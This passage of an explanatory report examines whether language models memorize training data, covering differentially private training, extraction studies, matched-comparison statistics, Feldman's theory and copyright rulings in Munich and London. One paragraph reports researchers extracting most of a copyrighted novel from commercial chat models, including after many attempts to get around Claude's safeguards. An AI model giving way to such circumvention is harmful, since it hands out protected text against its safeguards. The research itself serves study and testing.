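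The guarantee also covers only single sequences of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count as separate records. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times. In the worst case, the limits for seven copies add up to ε = 14, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 1.2 million and offers almost no protection. The actual leakage may be far smaller, but the proof doesn't guarantee that. The same problem affects people whose details appear on many web pages. Protecting them would require treating everything about one person as a single record, which is hard with web text.

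The cost in performance was large. These are scores on three standard tests, in percent:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe explain some of its lead over VaultGemma. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of text generated by both models and GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. Rare facts probably suffer most, because a model has trouble learning a fact from only a few sequences when training limits the influence of each one.

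Applying differential privacy only when fine-tuning an ordinary model takes less compute than using it throughout training. This protects the fine-tuning data, including a company's private records, but *VaultGemma* warns that calling the resulting model private can create a false sense of security. The base model may already have memorized personal details from the web, and private fine-tuning doesn't erase them.

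## The claim that models only generalize

People who say that models only generalize may mean any of three things:

1. The model stores no training items.
2. A typical training item leaves no trace that anyone could recover.
3. When a model outputs training text word for word, the text was predictable enough to produce without memorizing it.

These claims need separate tests, because a model could store a few books in full and still retain almost nothing about most of its training data.

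AI developers often make the broadest claim, that models store no copies. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) says developers argue that training extracts statistical patterns instead. The legal blog TechnoLlama reports that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, told the High Court in London that its model contains only learned parameters. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was more careful, telling the US Copyright Office in 2023 that research had found extremely small rates of memorization. Such rates are compatible with models storing some works.

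Plaintiffs argue that models do store copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and reproduced large parts of them in answer to simple questions. The argument from predictability comes mainly from researchers.

### Patterns and copies

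One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that models store no training items. The books that Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce provide several, and commercial chat systems provide more. Rijo describes a January 2026 study in which Stanford researchers recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for $2.44 and without bypassing any safeguards. They recovered 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after 258 attempts to get around its safeguards. They recovered only about 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but it kept refusing at chapter boundaries, so that figure may reflect the refusals more than how much the model had memorized.

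Developers can still be right that training stores only statistical patterns, because that describes the storage format, and the parameters contain no text file. But patterns range from very general to very specific, a point the Copyright Office took from Cooper and Grimmelmann in its 2025 report. A model that gives each correct next token in a chapter a probability near 1 has stored a statistical pattern that anyone with the model can use to rebuild the chapter.

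Some of the disagreement is about the word "contain". *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) says a model has memorized a training example if someone can induce it to generate a very close copy. It adds that this does not mean the model "contains" its training data in the sense that anyone could retrieve an arbitrary example. That is correct, but a model can still store a particular book even if it doesn't store every book it was trained on.

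### What a typical item leaves behind

The claim about typical items is much closer to the truth. Models don't reproduce most random passages from books, web pages and code verbatim. On web text without duplicates, a simple membership test does no better than guessing once the ratio of training data to parameters is high. The stronger LiRA attack found a weak signal in some models, so "no trace" is an exaggeration.

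Low rates of copying in everyday use are weaker evidence for this claim than they seem. In a lawsuit by news publishers, OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, or 0.00012%, according to Rijo. The publishers' experts found similarly low rates. But few users ask a chatbot to recite an old news article, so the rate of regurgitation in everyday use doesn't measure how much the models have stored.

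The publishers' experts also tried to extract the articles deliberately, using more than 250 million prompts, non-public models and settings that the ordinary chatbot doesn't offer. They still recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of each. These results suggest that a typical article is hard to recover, but they also show that the models had stored parts of some articles.

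### The case for predictability

Morris and colleagues object that a model may work out an answer without having memorized it, and add that people can coerce language models into producing almost any string. Some extractions still succeeded on models trained with their largest sets of web text, and they attribute these to generalization.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea more directly by deleting text and training again:

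1. They trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text.
2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the documents for which it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for about 152,000.
3. They deleted every exact copy of those 50-token sequences from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and repeated the test.

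The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. The researchers then tried stricter filters. The strictest deleted any stretch of training text that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with a listed sequence, and the models still completed about 1% of the sequences.

The surviving sequences suggest that this is weaker support for predictability than it looks. Liu and colleagues picked some at random, searched the training data for similar text, and found near-copies of every one they picked. With stricter filters, the surviving sequences shifted from texts such as famous quotations to simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had creatively composed the missing text.

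*Train Once, Answer All* repeats this experiment with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Many of the texts the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. Such text exists in many slightly different versions, so deleting the exact copies of one version leaves many others for a model to learn from.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on scrambled versions of texts published too recently to be in their training data. One method replaced about half the tokens in each version with random ones. After fine-tuning on up to 2,000 versions of a text of about 250 tokens, even a model with 500 million parameters could reproduce the original word for word. No version contained a long stretch of the original, but each token remained in about half of them, so together the versions contained the whole text.

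The model in that experiment had memorized the text from fragments. This is a serious problem for anyone who searches for matching strings to decide whether a text was in the training data, but it gives little support to the view that models reproduce long passages because the passages are predictable. Liu and colleagues themselves say that most of the texts a model can complete are ones it trained on, and that the exceptions are either simple or missed by the string search.

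### How a matched comparison works

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues reply to both papers. They object that near-copies contaminated the text that the other researchers treated as unseen. They also point out that the failure of one extraction method says nothing about results from another. But they accept that copying alone proves little, and they propose to measure how much of it predictability can explain. Their matched comparison has five steps:

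1. Choose the passages to test, called candidates.
2. Collect control passages of the same kind, length and format that the model never saw, even as near-copies.
3. Run the same extraction procedure on every passage and record a score, such as the probability of the exact continuation.
4. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate and use the control scores to set a threshold.
5. Count a candidate as memorized only if its score is above the threshold.

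The threshold comes from a simple counting rule. With N controls and a false-positive rate of α, the threshold is the K-th highest control score, where:

K = α × (N + 1), rounded down

With 5,000 controls and α at 0.1%, K is 5, so a candidate must score above the fifth-highest control. If the model had never seen the candidate, its score would be like one more draw from the control scores. It would then be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the ranking, and its chance of ranking in the top five would be 5 in 5,001, or about 0.1%. The only assumption needed is that candidates and controls would score alike if the model had seen neither, so the result doesn't depend on how language models work.

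The method needs no special rules for coerced output. Cooper and colleagues put passages in the prompt and asked a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat them. It repeated 70.1% of 3,000 training passages exactly, and 70.6% of 3,000 passages that were not in its training data. Because the two rates are nearly equal, the comparison gives no evidence of memorization.

They also tested an earlier method that searches for a short, often nonsensical prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. With Llama 2 13B, the search worked for both a famous quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. Morris and colleagues are therefore right that getting a model to output a sentence doesn't prove the model memorized it.

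The two groups would also agree about the web text that Morris and colleagues used. For models trained on the largest datasets, extraction succeeded about as often on training passages as on unseen ones, so a matched comparison would find little or no memorization there either.

### Wikipedia passages

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, and the controls were 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after collection of the training data ended. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue by greedy decoding.

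| Length of the ending | Training passages reproduced exactly | False-positive floor set by unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Predictability could account for about a quarter of the 10-token matches and at most a twentieth of the 50-token matches. The 50-token figure is too high because it rests on a single control passage that the model reproduced, and that passage turned out not to be unseen.

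The model reproduced ten times as many short endings as long ones, but the long endings provide more evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues repeated the comparison using extraction probabilities instead of greedy decoding and allowed a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. After subtracting that rate, they counted 2.64% of the 50-token endings as memorized, compared with 1.06% of the 10-token endings. A short ending can be likely without any memorization, so only a very high probability distinguishes it from the controls.

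### A census of single books

A claim about one book needs a different design because there is no larger population of passages to sample. Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books in Llama 3.1's training data with a book the same author published after data collection ended. They scored every 50-token continuation in both books with the sliding window from their earlier study, then used the highest probability in the unseen book as the threshold for the training book.

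First they had to remove quotations from the unseen books. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was surely in the model's training data. Leaving the poem in would have set the threshold far too high.

The thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. A probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens is an average of about 38% per token. No passage of the author's own prose in the unseen book was that predictable.

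| Book | Share above the threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

The fourth book, Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, had only one passage above its threshold, so the method can find almost nothing in a book that was in the training data.

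Much of the memorized text would never be generated in practice. Producing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of success. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractable only if it passes the matched comparison and the model would also produce it within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, which requires a probability of about 3 in 100,000, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, and 18.7% is extractable if up to five token edits are allowed.

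### How good the controls are

These results are reliable only if the controls closely match the candidates. If the controls are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memorization, the threshold will be too low and the comparison will overstate memorization.

The Wikipedia test could have this problem, since entries from 2024 may describe people and events the model had never encountered. The same flaw has undermined many membership inference studies. The difference in dates probably matters little for 50-token endings, which the model almost never reproduced from unseen entries, but it could explain part of the gap for 10-token endings.

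The comparison between the books has a similar weakness. Llama 3.1 had presumably read many reviews and summaries of *The Da Vinci Code* but none of Dan Brown's later novel. Knowing the plot and characters makes a book's wording somewhat easier to predict, even for a model that has never seen the text, and this could push borderline passages over the threshold. It is unlikely to explain most of the result, because more than half of the book exceeds the threshold by a factor of at least 100,000.

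Sometimes researchers can't find a closely matched control. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so they would have to use other unseen mysteries or general English prose. In such cases, Cooper and colleagues recommend describing the controls and qualifying the claim accordingly.

The opposite error can also occur if some controls are near-copies of training text, because they raise the threshold and hide real memorization. As with any extraction test, a low score doesn't rule out memorization.

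### Why accuracy can require memorization

The word "only" in "models only generalize" implies that memorizing and generalizing are opposites. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model may have to memorize individual examples to do well on new ones. He studied classifiers, which assign labels such as "bird" to inputs such as photographs. His measure of how far a classifier has memorized the label of one example is:

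P(correct label after training with the example) − P(correct label after training without it)

Suppose the training set has n photographs. Each label covers many kinds of picture, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A few kinds are common and many are rare, so some will appear in the training set exactly once.

If one of these kinds makes up about one in n of all photographs, there is a good chance that another example will appear among the next n, and memorizing the first one's label will help classify it. If the kind is far rarer, memorizing the label is almost useless. A single example isn't enough to tell which case applies. A classifier that ignores every one-off example will miss the useful ones, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize them all.

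Feldman proves that the cost of not doing so is at least:

extra error = τ × (expected number of one-off training examples that the classifier gets wrong)

Here τ is the average true frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. In his example, there are 50,000 kinds with frequencies that follow Zipf's law, and 50,000 training examples. A kind seen once would appear 0.47 times on average in the next 50,000 examples. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind. With ten equally common labels, a classifier that doesn't memorize these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible classifier, which is wrong about 15% of the time.

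The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Kinds with a frequency near one in n make up a substantial share of the data. Without them, the cost is negligible.
- The classifier doesn't know in advance how common each kind is, and it can't work out the label of a new kind from the others.
- Getting one example right makes the classifier more likely to be right about others of the same kind.
- Any incorrect labels are rare enough that the label on a one-off example is still the best guess.

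Feldman thinks deep neural networks probably meet the third condition, though he demonstrates it for simpler methods. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* describes a later proof with a similar conclusion but says it is unclear how far these results apply to more typical datasets.

Feldman also points to differentially private training, which prevents a model from memorizing individual labels. In one study he cites, it reduced accuracy on a set of house-number photographs from 92.8% to 82.7%. This fits his theory, but the noise that private training adds can harm learning in other ways.

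His argument is about labels, which contain very little information. Picking one of ten labels takes 3.3 bits, while a 50-token passage of prose takes about 200. By analogy, a language model would benefit from storing a rare fact that appears once in its training data, but not from storing the sentence that contains it.

The argument also concerns examples that appear once, whereas the passages that language models reproduce have usually appeared many times in the training data. When Lee and colleagues removed duplicate text before training, their models copied far less and predicted new text about as well or better. So a model may need to memorize some things to generalize well, but this doesn't mean it needs to store whole novels.

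### What courts have decided

Two courts reached opposite conclusions in November 2025 about whether a model contains copies. In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the Regional Court in Munich ruled that memorizing song lyrics in a model is an act of reproduction under copyright law (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). The law firm CMS says the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters. It was enough that the model could produce recognizable lyrics.

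According to a press release quoted by HODL FM, the court also rejected coincidence as an explanation because the lyrics were too long and complex. This is an informal version of the argument behind the matched comparison. It is stronger for distinctive verses than for a short, conventional chorus.

Getty Images argued in London that Stable Diffusion became an infringing copy as soon as Stability AI made it. The High Court disagreed. In a passage quoted by the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025), the judge found that the model's parameters "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". This would go too far as a general description of Stable Diffusion, because *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* recovered about 100 training images from it. But the case concerned Getty's pictures, and the legal publisher Chambers reports that Getty accepted that the parameters did not store them.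 So the two courts were considering different facts as well as different laws.

Neither ruling had settled the question by late 2026. The music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that the OpenAI case was still under appeal on 31 July, when the Munich court ruled for GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno. The Suno decision was not final either. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared Suno's model to JPEG and MP3 files, which store approximate versions of pictures and sound. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

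*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that American courts had not yet decided whether a model can itself be a copy of a work it has memorized, though some had rejected the broader theory that a model is automatically a derivative of everything in its training data. Lemley and Cooper think that under current law courts will most likely take a functional approach, in which a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting that work is straightforward, but they find this unsatisfying as policy. Lemley discloses that he previously represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases and had no clients as of July 2026.

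Under that test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably not contain a copy of *Sandman Slim*, but it would probably contain one of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which researchers extracted using a prompt of a few words. *The Da Vinci Code* is harder to classify because the model has memorized most of the book, but someone would need the right prefixes and up to 100,000 attempts per passage to extract an eighth of it.
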